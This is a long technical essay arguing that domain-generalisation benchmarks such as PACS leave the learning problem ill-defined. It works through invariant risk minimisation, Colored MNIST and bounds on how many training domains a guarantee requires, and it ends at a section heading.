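# Domain generalisation from three or four training domains: why benchmarks such as PACS leave the learning problem ill-defined

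## The task, the PACS benchmark, and three ways a learning problem can go wrong

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of building a classifier that works on a kind of data absent from its training. In a typical case, a program learns to recognise dogs, horses and guitars from labelled photographs, paintings and cartoons, and must then recognise them in sketches. The problem has practical importance because conditions differ between where people collect data and where they use the model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, mention self-driving cars that perform badly in unfamiliar light or weather, and medical systems that learn from one hospital's records and fail at another.

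In ordinary supervised learning, there is a probability distribution P over pairs of an input x (an image) and a label y (the class of object in it). The learner receives examples drawn independently from P and returns a predictor f. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures the error on a single example, and the aim is to make the risk, the expected loss over P, low. Since the learner has only the sample and not P, the standard method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training examples. This makes sense because the test examples come from the same P, so if the sample is large and the class of predictors is not too rich, a low average loss on the training examples implies a low average loss on the test examples.

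Domain generalisation drops the assumption that all the data come from a single distribution P. A domain is a probability distribution over inputs and labels, such as "sketches of seven object classes", and the word is also used for the dataset drawn from it. The learner gets labelled data from several source domains and is then tested on a target domain from which it saw no data in training. ERM still applies: the learner pools the source data, ignores which domain each example came from, and minimises the average error. Domain adaptation is a related problem in which the learner also gets unlabelled data from the target, so it can learn what sketches look like, for example, before being tested on them.

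Methods must make up for the missing data, and in practice they do so by assuming that some relation between features and label holds in every domain considered. Such a relation is called an invariance, and a feature whose relation to the label changes between domains is called spurious. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. If most cows in a collection of images stand on green pasture and most camels in desert, a network can do well by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow at the beach.

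Suppose every training cow stood on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal's shape and a rule based on the background would both make no errors on the training data. The learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to choose one predictor over another that fits equally well, determines which rule it learns. The network's architecture, its earlier training on other images, and the optimiser all contribute to this bias. Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical case in which a label depends on its cause through a coefficient of a million, and an effect of the label is a million times larger than the label. With fewer examples than input dimensions, either variable can be used to fit the training data exactly. Predicting from the cause requires much larger coefficients than predicting from the effect, so a procedure that favours small coefficients produces a predictor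 based on the effect, even though the effect's relation to the label changes from domain to domain.

### PACS and its sister datasets

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced the PACS benchmark in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, naming it after its four domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. It holds 9,991 images in seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house, person), chosen because they were common to several existing image collections and Google Images, which supplied the images. Earlier benchmarks contained only photographs, which differed in camera type or in the habits of whoever collected them. Li and colleagues thought these benchmarks were too easy, because modern networks already handled much of the difference between domains, and poorly motivated, because anyone who needs more photographs can easily collect them, whereas sketches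 and particular styles of art are scarce. They therefore chose domains "maximally distinct from each other", and by their measure the loss of accuracy on a new domain is about twice that in VLCS, an older photographic set.

The protocol, held-out-domain evaluation, is to train on three domains, test on the fourth, repeat until each domain has been the target once, and average the four accuracies. Other commonly used datasets are evaluated the same way. The counts below come from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, whose test suite DomainBed combines these five datasets with two synthetic ones.

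| Dataset | Domains | Sources per run | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | 3 | 7 | 9,991 |
| VLCS | four photograph collections (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007) | 3 | 5 | 10,729 |
| Office-Home | art, clipart, product, real | 3 | 65 | 15,588 |
| Terra Incognita | four locations of wildlife camera traps | 3 | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | 5 | 345 | 586,575 |

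DomainNet has almost sixty times as many images as PACS but only two more source domains. The number of images has grown much faster than the number of source domains, which is what matters for learning about domains. Although PACS provides only three source domains, Li and colleagues write that they ultimately expect many, and they designed their method to limit the growth in its number of parameters as domains are added.

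The datasets also differ in how easily their domains can be seen as a sample from a larger population. The camera-trap locations are plausibly a few of many possible locations, and a fifth would be another of the same kind. It is much less clear what population the four PACS domains (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch) are a sample of, or what a fifth domain would be.

### Three goals under one name

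R(f, P) denotes the risk of predictor f on domain P. Researchers use "domain generalisation" for at least three goals, and the best predictor for one is not necessarily the best for another.

The average-case goal assumes a meta-distribution, a probability distribution from which both the source and target domains are drawn. The learner should make R(f, P) small on average over new draws of P. Blanchard, Lee and Scott formulated the problem this way in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011), and Blanchard returned to it with other co-authors in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017). Their method also uses the unlabelled test sample, on the hypothesis that a domain's inputs carry information about its task, so it falls between strict domain generalisation and domain adaptation. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior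 Drift* (2025) has the same goal, accurate labels on "a new, random domain", and estimates performance by averaging the error over several held-out domains.

The worst-case goal replaces the probability distribution with a family of domains and seeks the predictor whose largest risk over that family is as small as possible. Arjovsky and colleagues adopt this goal, with a family that at first contains every possible condition, observable or hypothetical, including one in which someone switches off the Sun. If the family includes all domains, the goal cannot rank classifiers. For any classifier, there is some domain in which every label differs from its output, so every classifier has a worst-case error of 100 per cent. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) states the goal over all possible domains, then states that generalising to arbitrary domains is impossible without further structure.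 *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats both points in almost the same words.

Halfway through their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues note that they have not yet said how the environments relate, and then supply that structure. They assume a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise. The family consists of all environments produced by interventions on those equations that don't change the expected label given its direct causes and that keep the noise in the label within bounds. This is a strong assumption, but it makes the learning problem well-defined.

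The single-target goal is a low R(f, T) for one particular target T. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) defines the field this way, as seeking minimum error on an unseen test domain whose distribution differs from that of every source. The definition places no other condition on the target.

Authors often switch between the goals. The causal survey *Domain Generalization* (2022) moves within a few lines from the error on one unseen target to a classifier that is ideally "optimal for all domains". *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) assumes a family of domains "somehow related to each other" but does not specify the relation, which the problem definition needs.

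The ambiguity in work on PACS goes back to the paper that introduced it. Li and colleagues argue for a model applicable to "any target domain", which suggests a concern with the worst case, or at least a broad average, but they report accuracy on one target at a time and the mean of the four. The ranking of methods in their results depends on which goal one chooses. Their network has the highest mean accuracy of nine methods, at 69.21 per cent. The Domain Separation Network, which they borrowed from domain adaptation, does best in the worst case, because Sketch is the hardest target for every method they tried and it scores 58.58 there against their network's 57.51. For paintings alone, the best choice is uDICA, an older kernel method, which scores 64.57 against their network's 62.86. The table has no error bars, so differences of a point or two prove little about the methods themselves.

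The mean does not quite measure the average-case goal either. Each run trains on a different set of three domains, so the four accuracies come from four different models, and 69.21 per cent is not the expected accuracy of any single predictor. As an estimate over a meta-distribution, the mean is also based on four domains that the designers chose for their differences, from a population that nobody has described.

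### Hard, underdetermined, ill-defined

Complaints about domain generalisation tend to confuse three different faults, which can be separated using the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard's conditions for a well-posed problem. He held in the early twentieth century that such a problem has a solution, that the solution is unique, and that it is stable, meaning that a small change in the data produces only a small change in the solution.

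A problem may meet all these conditions and still be hard, because solving it takes a great deal of data or computation. In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024) prove a hardness result of this kind, a lower bound on the number of training domains that any algorithm needs to reach a given accuracy, however many examples each domain supplies. The remedy for hardness is more domains or more computing time.

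An underdetermined problem has no unique solution because several predictors fit the source domains equally well but disagree on the target, as when the cows in the source domains always stand on grass. The goal may be clear even though the data do not single out the predictor that meets it, and one more suitable source domain, such as cows on beaches, could resolve this. The solution can also be unstable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) finds the method of Arjovsky and colleagues "extremely fragile to sampling", so that an invariance present in the true distributions can vanish in a finite sample from them.

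A problem is ill-defined if its statement does not fix what counts as a correct solution. Hadamard's conditions cannot yet be applied to such a problem, because they concern properties of the solution, such as existence and uniqueness. Here the statement does not specify how the target domain relates to the source domains. A sentence added to the statement could specify this, for instance by naming a meta-distribution or a family of domains, but more images from the same sources could not.

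PACS fixes the correct answer for the evaluator, who can measure accuracy on the labelled sketches. But the learner's problem consists only of the information available to the learner, which does not include the target sketches. Similarly, a contest to guess the number in a sealed envelope has an exact scoring rule, but nothing a contestant knows bears on the answer.

A better reply is that all learning from examples has this problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that anyone who uses ERM assumes that training and test data share a distribution, and that this assumption is untestable. They are right, so an untestable assumption is not enough to make a problem ill-defined. But in supervised learning the assumption is part of the problem, so every method shares it, whereas on PACS each method relies on "a different (untestable) type of invariance", in their words. The benchmark therefore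 ranks methods that are in effect solving different problems.

### Colored MNIST with two targets

The synthetic dataset Colored MNIST makes the gap easy to see, because every relevant quantity is known. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits. They give each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and then flip it with probability 0.25. The digit's shape therefore predicts the final label 75 per cent of the time in every domain. They then colour each image red or green to match its final label, but use the other colour with a probability that varies by domain. This probability is 0.1 in one source domain and 0.2 in the other, so colour predicts the label 90 and 80 per cent of the time. In the target domain it is 0.9, so colour is right only 10 per cent of the time.

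ERM fails here because colour predicts the label better than the digit does on the source data. Kamath and colleagues reduce each image to two bits, one for digit and one for colour. Over the pooled sources, the digit bit is wrong 25 per cent of the time and the colour bit 15 per cent. The probability that colour is right and the digit wrong is 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125, and the probability of the reverse is 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125. When the two bits disagree, the best guess on the source data is therefore the label that colour indicates. ERM learns to predict from colour alone, which is wrong 90 per cent of the time on the target. Arjovsky and colleagues found a similar failure on real digit images, where a network trained by ERM scored 87.4 per cent on the sources and 17.1 on the target. Their own method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), is designed to find features for which the same classifier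 is optimal in every source domain. It scored 70.8 per cent on the sources and 66.9 on the target.

The advantage of ignoring colour here depends on the target domain, although the result is usually taken to show that ERM relied on a spurious feature. We could leave every image in the two source domains unchanged and replace the target with one in which colour predicts the correct label 85 per cent of the time.

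| Accuracy (%) | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target with colour at 10% | Target with colour at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | 90 | 80 | 10 | 85 |
| Digit rule | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The digit rule is more accurate on the original target, by 75 per cent to 10, but the colour rule is more accurate on the replacement, by 85 per cent to 75. Because the training data are the same in both cases, no procedure that uses only those data can choose the better rule both times. The two rules are equally accurate on a target where the colour rule is right 75 per cent of the time, and the training data do not show whether the target will be above or below that level.

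The 85 per cent target satisfies the survey definition, which requires only that the target's distribution differ from each source's, although it lies between the two sources and may hardly seem new. Researchers have also used such targets. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) includes tests with colour flips of 0.1 and 0.2 alongside the reversed 0.9, and gives 75 per cent as the ideal accuracy, which is the ideal for a predictor that ignores colour. With a flip of 0.1, a predictor using colour alone would reach 90 per cent.

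The colour rule beats the digit rule on both sources, so strictly the example is not one of underdetermination. A learner that discards colour relies on the extra premise that a relation seen to vary between 80 and 90 per cent might vary without limit. Which rule is better is settled once the goal and the range of domains are stated. Kamath and colleagues consider all domains in which the digit's reliability stays fixed and colour's lies strictly between 0 and 100 per cent. If the goal is the best worst-case performance, the digit rule is the right choice, because the colour rule fails almost totally in some of these domains. If the goal is the best average performance, the colour rule wins whenever colour's mean reliability over the meta-distribution exceeds 75 per cent. It loses if reliability is uniform between 0 and 100 per cent, where the mean is 50, and wins if reliability is uniform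 between 70 and 100 per cent, where the mean is 85.

How much of this applies to PACS is open to dispute. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that in their other datasets, unlike Colored MNIST, the domain changes how images look but probably not their correct labels. A sketched dog is still a dog, whatever the target domain. A predictor that made no errors in any domain would therefore satisfy all three goals at once, and people who easily recognise what sketches and cartoons show come close to this. The goals lead to different choices only among predictors that still make mistakes, each in its own set of domains, and these are the predictors that a benchmark exists to compare.

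### The argument in steps

The argument that benchmarks such as PACS leave the learning problem ill-defined has steps that need different kinds of evidence. We can read a benchmark's definition to find what it leaves unstated, but we need theorems to determine how many domains suffice and experiments to measure the effect of large shifts. The inference from step 4 to step 5 is the most open to challenge, because it holds only if the learner has nothing but source data to draw on. Someone who already knows how drawings differ from photographs may be able to rank predictors without having seen any sketches from the target domain.

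1. The benchmark does not state how the target domain relates to the source domains. It names neither a meta-distribution nor a family of domains.
2. Three source domains are too few for a learner to infer that relation from the data.
3. The shifts between domains are large, so predictors that do equally well on the sources can differ widely on the target.
4. Source data therefore cannot rank the predictors that survive training.
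5. So only data from the target can show which of them is best, and those are the data that the problem withholds.

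## How many training domains a guarantee requires

When the goal is good performance on new domains, each training domain counts as one observation, however many images it holds. Ten thousand more photographs would give a more precise estimate of a classifier's error rate on photographs, but would not show how much the error rate varies between domains. The relevant sample size on PACS is therefore three, and the second step of the argument against the benchmark is that three is too few.

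Testing a finished classifier is easier than learning one, so a test on three domains shows the strongest guarantee that three domains could give. Suppose a tester draws three domains at random from a meta-distribution and finds that the classifier's error is acceptably low on all of them. If the classifier fails on a randomly drawn domain with probability γ, it passes on all three with probability (1 − γ)³, which equals 0.05 when γ is 0.63. At 95 per cent confidence, three successes therefore exclude only failure rates above 63 per cent. Excluding failure rates above 5 per cent at the same confidence takes 59 domains without a single failure.

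| Domains tested, all successes | Highest failure rate not excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 (as many as PACS has sources) | 63% |
| 5 (as many as DomainNet has sources) | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

These figures are limits on what the test can rule out, and the classifier may be much better than they suggest. If someone considered every failure rate equally likely at the start, three successes would lead them to put the chance of failure on the next domain at one in five, which is useful evidence but far from a guarantee. Switching to the average-case goal does not help. A classifier could make no errors on 37 per cent of domains and get every example wrong on the rest, for an average error of 63 per cent, and there would still be a one in twenty chance of seeing no errors on three random domains.

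The guarantee is weaker when the classifier is learned, because the learner chooses it for doing well on the same three domains. If the learner chooses from K candidates, the probability that at least one bad candidate succeeds on all n training domains is at most K(1 − γ)ⁿ. Going from one candidate to ten raises the failure rate that three domains cannot rule out from 63 to 83 per cent, and raises the number of domains needed to bring that rate down to 5 per cent from 59 to 104. A neural network can represent far more than ten classifiers, so a useful guarantee has to count only the differences between classifiers that matter for the goal.

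### Counting classifiers by where they fail

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, work out how many domains a learner needs to see, which they call the domain sample complexity. In their model, the learner draws n domains independently from a meta-distribution, gets labelled examples from each, and picks a classifier from a given class. A classifier fails on a domain if its error rate there exceeds a threshold τ, such as 0.3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen classifier must fail on at most a share γ of domains. Their only assumption about the domains is that some classifier in the class has an error rate of at most τ − α on all of them, where α is a margin. The domains need not resemble one another or share a causal structure.

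This goal is stricter than that of Blanchard, Lee and Scott, whose guarantee holds on average over new domains. Dwork and colleagues point out that an average error of 0.25 is compatible with perfect performance on three quarters of domains and complete failure on the rest.

Their measure adapts the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Dwork, Hu and Shao replace inputs with domains, and labels with success or failure. A class shatters a set of domains if, for every way of dividing the set in two, it contains a classifier with error below τ − α on every domain in one part and above τ on every domain in the other. The domain shattering dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of domains that the class shatters. A class that shatters photos, paintings and cartoons contains a classifier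 for each of the eight patterns of success and failure, so a classifier's success on photos and paintings implies nothing about its success on cartoons.

The paper gives an example with two classifiers. The steady classifier has an error of 0.3 on every domain. The uneven classifier has no errors on half the domains and an error of 0.5 on the other half. Take τ = 0.4 and α = 0.05. This class shatters any single domain on which the uneven classifier fails, since the steady one succeeds there. It cannot shatter two domains, because that would take four classifiers, so d = 1. If τ were 0.55, neither classifier would ever fail, d would be 0, and the learner could pick either one without seeing any data.

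Dwork and colleagues use the example to show how ERM can go wrong. The uneven classifier has an average error of 0.25 over all domains, so with enough pooled data ERM selects it over the steady one, even though it does no better than chance on half the domains. Their alternative, min-max ERM, selects the classifier with the lowest maximum error across the training domains. With only three training domains of equal size, the classifier that either procedure selects depends on which domains were drawn.

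| Training domains on which the uneven classifier fails | Probability | Its pooled error | Its largest error | ERM picks | Min-max ERM picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | uneven | uneven |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0.17 | 0.5 | uneven | steady |
| 2 | 3/8 | 0.33 | 0.5 | steady | steady |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | steady | steady |

ERM picks the uneven classifier half the time, and min-max ERM picks it one time in eight. As the number of domains grows, ERM picks it more often and min-max ERM less often. With 59 domains, ERM picks it about 94 per cent of the time and min-max ERM almost never does. Whether ERM is wrong to pick it depends on the goal, because the uneven classifier is better on average, by 0.25 to 0.3.

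For min-max ERM, the paper proves an upper bound on the share of domains where the chosen classifier fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, that share is at most

(d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n.

The number of images does not appear in this formula and matters only because each domain must supply enough examples to estimate error rates accurately. The proof extends the counting argument above. Min-max ERM returns a classifier that succeeds on all n training domains, because the class contains at least one that does, but this classifier may succeed on them by luck and fail on many others. Instead of counting the K candidates, the proof counts the patterns of success and failure that the class can produce on 2n domains, and a small d keeps that count low.

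At n = 3 the bound gives no guarantee. If the constant factor is 1, d = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 1.4, but a share can never exceed 1. The proof leads to the same result without assuming a value for the constant. It requires a γ for which (1 − γ/4)ⁿ is at most δ divided by twice the number of patterns. At n = 3 the left side is at least 0.42 and the right side is at most 0.025, so no value of γ works. Even if the class could produce only one pattern, the inequality would require at least 13 domains.

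An upper bound too loose to guarantee anything might only reflect a weak proof, so Dwork and colleagues also prove a lower bound to show that no other method could do much better. The simplest version of their construction has two domains, one common and one rare. Every classifier in the class is right on the common domain, so data from it doesn't help the learner choose between them. The rare domain has two possible versions with conflicting labels, only one of which is real, and no classifier does well on both. A learner that has not seen the rare domain has to guess which version is real.

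If the rare domain has probability q, three draws miss it with probability (1 − q)³. The learner must then guess between the two versions, and for one of them it guesses wrong at least half the time. A wrong guess makes it fail on a share q of domains. The probability of this failure is at least (1 − q)³/2, which exceeds 5 per cent for any q below 0.54. So with three training domains, no learner can guarantee a failure rate below 54 per cent at 95 per cent confidence in this construction, even though d is only 1. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 5 per cent at the same confidence takes at least 45 domains.

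The general proof uses d rare domains, each with two possible versions. It implies that a learner needs at least 1.25d domains to guarantee a failure rate of 5 per cent. The upper and lower bounds agree apart from constants and the log² n factor, so the number of domains required grows roughly in proportion to d. However, the lower bound applies to a slightly stricter error threshold than τ, and it applies to the original family of domains only after the constructed domains are added to that family.

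The number of training domains that PACS would need is hard to determine because it depends on d, which Dwork and colleagues note is, like the VC dimension, generally hard to compute. They prove that d is at most of the order of the VC dimension times log(1/α), but for a large network this bound is too high to be useful. There is some reason to expect d to be large when domains look very different, because a sufficiently flexible network could detect an image's style and classify the image correctly or incorrectly depending on that style. A class that contains all such networks shatters every set of styles that they can tell apart.

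### Unlimited images from each domain

Wang and colleagues' lower bound applies to the average-case goal and holds even when the learner has unlimited data from every training domain. In their hard case, all domains share the same m inputs. Each input has a true label, which is the best guess over the whole population of domains. In any one domain, the input's usual label matches the true label with probability (1 + μ)/2 and is the opposite otherwise, where μ is between 0 and 1. Each domain therefore gives one noisy observation of each true label, like one toss of a biased coin. Unlimited images from a domain reveal its usual labels exactly, but only another domain can provide more observations.

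Let V be the VC dimension of the class, with m no larger than V. The theorem states that if the number of training domains n is at least V, then for every learning algorithm there is a distribution of domains on which its expected error exceeds that of the best classifier by at least

c · min((m − 1)/(nμ), √((m − 1)/n)),

where c is 1/54 in the proof. If the first expression is the smaller, halving this floor takes twice as many domains, and if the second is, four times as many.

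PACS does not meet the condition n ≥ V, because the VC dimension of a modern network is far above three. The theorem still limits what three domains can guarantee, because a learner with V domains could discard all but three, so the best guarantee from three cannot be better than the best from V. Substituting n = m = V into the formula gives slightly less than 1/54, or about 1.9 percentage points of excess error.

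That floor is low, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the true value is higher when n is below V, but they have not proved it. They also write that their theorem predicts failures on benchmarks with few domains, citing the original Colored MNIST, where the learner has two source domains and the best algorithms did no better than random guessing. A learner using only the digit could reach 75 per cent accuracy, about 25 points higher, and a floor of under 2 points cannot explain that gap. A better explanation is that the target domain reverses the relation between colour and label, which puts it far outside the range of the two sources.

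The hard case also requires the same input to have opposite labels in different domains, which does not happen in PACS. If labels never conflict, one domain is enough to determine the label of every input it contains, so repeated votes are unnecessary. The paper acknowledges that it assumes domains share inputs. It leaves to future work the case where each domain has its own inputs, which it describes as common in the real world.

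Dwork and colleagues' lower bound also relies on reversed labels, but in its simplest version only one of the two conflicting domains exists. All existing domains therefore agree on their labels, but this does not help a learner that cannot tell which of the two is real. A learner that had seen only photographs, and had no idea how drawings relate to them, would be in this position with sketches.

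Prior knowledge can remove the difficulty, as the same paper points out. Suppose that the inputs of different domains do not overlap and one classifier is best on all of them. A learner that knows the whole family of domains can then output that classifier without any training domains, so the domain sample complexity is zero, however large d is. This requires knowing how every possible domain is labelled, including sketches, which held-out-domain evaluation is supposed to withhold. But weaker knowledge might be enough. Someone who knows that a drawing usually keeps the outline of its subject can dismiss the possibility that sketches of dogs are labelled as horses. The lower bounds therefore apply to a learner that cannot rule out the reversed version, and they do not establish how many domains a learner with a suitable inductive bias would need.

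### Experiments that add domains

Wang and colleagues used Colored MNIST to test the effect of the number of training domains. They drew a probability uniformly between 0 and 1 for each training domain and used it as the chance that colour disagrees with the label. In the target domain this probability was 0.5, which makes colour useless, so the best expected accuracy is the 75 per cent achievable from the digit alone. The figures below are averages over five runs.

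| Training domains | ERM accuracy (%) | IRM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| 8 | 71.8 | 62.8 |
| 12 | 72.8 | 69.7 |
| 24 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| 48 | 73.9 | 72.2 |
| 192 | 74.4 | 72.9 |

All nine algorithms in the experiment did better with 192 domains than with four. ERM made more than three quarters of its total gain by twelve domains. IRM gained more from extra domains but remained behind ERM throughout. On a second dataset, made up of digits rotated by different angles, ERM's score rose from 93.5 per cent with four domains to 99.1 per cent with 192.

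In both tests the target lies in the middle of the range from which the training domains come; the rotated target, for example, is at 45 degrees, and its sources range from 0 to 90. Results on Colored MNIST also improve because colour's average reliability in the pooled training data approaches 50 per cent as the number of domains grows, which makes the pooled data resemble the target. With four random domains, colour predicts the label better than the digit does in the pooled data about one time in twelve, and with dozens of domains this almost never happens. The tests support the theory in a setting that satisfies its premises, but they do not test a target outside the range of the sources, which is arguably how sketches relate to photos, paintings and cartoons.

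When Wang and colleagues used a larger network with 192 domains, ERM reached 80.0 per cent accuracy in a single run, although the label noise should limit expected accuracy to 75 per cent. A likely explanation is that some images occur with the same noisy labels in both the training and the target data, since MNIST has only 70,000 images to divide among the domains. Some of the improvement at high domain counts may therefore come from these repeated images.

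The experimenters left out PACS because they could not make new domains for it by varying a single quantity such as colour or angle. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, did vary the number of sources on PACS, Office-Home and a digit benchmark. They trained a pretrained ResNet-18 network on one, two, three or six source domains, then subtracted the average training error on the sources from the error on the target. This gap usually shrank as they added domains. However, the results fluctuated without a clear trend when photos were the PACS target, and the number of sources made less difference when clipart was the Office-Home target.

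There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, PACS and Office-Home have only four domains each, so the six-source condition relies on MixStyle, a method that blends the feature statistics of pairs of source domains. The blends add variety, but they are not new draws from a population of styles, and they lack anything absent from all three original sources. Second, the gap is an indirect measure. If a more varied training set is harder to fit, training error rises and the gap shrinks, even if accuracy on the target does not change.

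Adding a source domain normally adds images. When photos are the target in PACS, the paintings and cartoons provide 4,392 training images, and adding the sketches brings the total to 8,321. Going from two sources to three therefore also almost doubles the size of the training set.

### Number, diversity and amount of data

Wang and colleagues also repeated the Colored MNIST experiment with between 1,000 and 70,000 images per domain. Comparing runs with similar total numbers of images helps to separate the effect of the number of domains from that of the amount of data.

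| Training domains | Images per domain | Total images | ERM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40,000 | 160,000 | 73.2 |
| 8 | 20,000 | 160,000 | 73.1 |
| 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 | 72.8 |
| 48 | 4,000 | 192,000 | 74.4 |
| 96 | 2,000 | 192,000 | 73.3 |
| 192 | 1,000 | 192,000 | 66.5 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or so mean little. Dividing the data among more domains had no clear effect until each domain had only 1,000 images, when accuracy fell by about 7 points. With four domains, increasing the images per domain from 1,000 to 40,000 raised accuracy from 51.5 to 73.2 per cent, a much larger gain than the one from increasing the number of domains from four to 192 with ERM in the main experiment.

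This is consistent with the claim that domains are what count, because that claim is about guarantees for a learner that already has plenty of images. Here the learner with 1,000 images per domain was short of both images and domains. Four domains can also be enough in practice when the target lies among them, and four random draws fall on both sides of this target seven times in eight.

*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026), a theoretical preprint without experiments, proposes that the number of images needed per domain falls in inverse proportion to the number of domains, down to a fixed minimum. The poor result with 1,000 images per domain fits this pattern.

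The proof contains an error, however. Separate classifiers, each fitted to its own domain, fit the training data at least as well as the single classifier with the lowest pooled error, but the proof claims the reverse. For example, if two domains give the same inputs opposite labels, separate classifiers can fit both perfectly, while any single classifier is wrong half the time on average. The bound on training error still holds if one classifier is the best in every domain, which may be roughly true of PACS.

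Zheng also bounds the error on the target, adding a term for the distance between the source and target distributions. More images from the same sources do not reduce this term. When the domains have no inputs in common, this term is more than twice the largest possible loss, so the bound is useless for a shift as large as that from photographs to sketches.

In the error bound of Wang, Bai and colleagues, some terms shrink as each domain supplies more images, but another shrinks only as the number of domains m grows. This term is proportional to √(log(2/δ)/m), divided by a factor that is larger when the domains have similar distributions in the network's internal representation. The factor also depends on the curvature of that representation. With three domains, δ = 0.05 and the constants from the proof, the term is about 6.7 divided by the factor. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is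 therefore uninformative unless the factor exceeds about 6.7.

So the learner needs fewer training domains when the domains in the whole family are similar, and more when they are diverse. This is consistent with researchers' frequent recommendation to use diverse training domains, because fewer of them may then be enough to represent a given family.

Dwork and colleagues make the first half of this precise. Suppose the domains fall into k groups such that any classifier that does well on one domain has nearly the same error on every other domain in that group. Then d is at most k, and if there is only one group, a single training domain is enough.

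One of their examples is a family of domains that all share the same labelling rule, as the PACS domains do. The probability of each input in any of these domains stays between 0.9 and 1/0.9 times its value in a reference domain. A classifier with an error of 0.3 on one domain in the family therefore cannot have an error above 0.37 on any other. Photographs and sketches differ far more than this, since an ordinary photograph has practically no chance of appearing among the sketches.

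Groups also explain why a few diverse domains can replace many. With four equally likely groups, random draws take 8.3 domains on average to include every group, but someone who knows the groups can choose one domain from each and stop at four. Similarly, in Colored MNIST, colour would still seem a better predictor than the digit after a hundred source domains in which it is right 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Two source domains would be enough to make colour useless in the pooled data if it were right 90 per cent of the time in one and 10 per cent in the other, and ERM would then do better to rely on the digit.

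Zheng reports that an earlier paper, by Zheng and Teng (2026), proves that under certain conditions, large shifts among the training domains bring the learned model close to one that uses only invariant relations, even when there are few domains. Zheng also notes that the proof has a weakness because it measures shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if one domain contains inputs that are impossible in the other. The result therefore requires domains with overlapping inputs and is least applicable to benchmarks like PACS, whose domains are the most diverse.

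The training domains must also vary in the ways that the target differs from them. Training on digits in many colours does not prepare a classifier for digits at new angles. Photos, paintings and cartoons differ in colour, texture and shading, but all three usually have some of each, while a sketch may be little more than black lines on white. Held-out-domain evaluation makes this problem unavoidable on PACS, because the four styles are so different that each is more or less its own group, and holding one out leaves no training domain from that group.

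### Styles that nobody drew at random

The 63 per cent limit and the bounds of Dwork and colleagues and Wang and colleagues all assume that the training domains and the target are random draws from the same meta-distribution. This is realistic in some applications. Dwork and colleagues mention a medical problem that motivated Blanchard, Lee and Scott, in which a program must identify cell types in blood samples and each patient is a domain. Researchers can define a population of patients and sample from it, so a statement about 95 per cent of new patients has a clear meaning.

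Nobody drew the four PACS styles this way, and there is no list of all styles and their probabilities from which they could have been drawn. "Sixty-three per cent of domains" therefore has no definite meaning for PACS. Engravings, children's drawings and X-ray images might each count as one domain, as hundreds, or not at all, and a classifier's failure rate would depend on that choice.

More styles would not solve this problem by themselves. If a classifier succeeded on 59 styles that researchers had chosen by hand, the 5 per cent limit would still not follow, because they might have chosen styles with plenty of labelled images online, and the classifier could do badly on rarer ones. A hand-picked set can also be harder than a random one, as Li and colleagues intended PACS to be. Success on it may then be stronger evidence than success on the same number of random styles, but how much stronger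 depends on how the chosen styles relate to the rest, which the benchmark does not specify.

For the same reason, the lower bounds do not apply directly to PACS. They show that a learner needs many random domains when it knows nothing else about the family, but they do not rule out generalising from three well-chosen styles to a fourth. To do that, the learner would need to know something that the three styles share with the fourth, such as a relation between shape and label that holds in all of them.

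## What three domains can and cannot show to be invariant

Most methods designed for domain generalisation look for such a relation by comparing the source domains. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) write that the key is to "generalize invariance from training domains to target domains".

1. Some relation between features and label is the same in every source domain.
2. A relation that is the same in every source domain is also the same in the target domain.
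3. The relation therefore holds in the target domain, and a classifier that relies on nothing else will work there.

Source data can test only premise 1, and they can refute it more easily than support it. If shading predicts the label differently in photographs and cartoons, those two domains are enough to show that its relation to the label is not invariant. But finding the same relation in photographs, paintings and cartoons shows only that it holds in those three domains.

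Premise 2 is the unproved step, and Arjovsky and colleagues isolate it in their theory. If a classifier's features are invariant over the whole family of domains, standard error bounds extend low error on the sources to the family. The remaining step is to show when invariance across the sources implies invariance across the family. They prove that it does for linear models with enough domains, but write that they were unable to formulate a similar condition for non-linear models.

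### What each method holds constant

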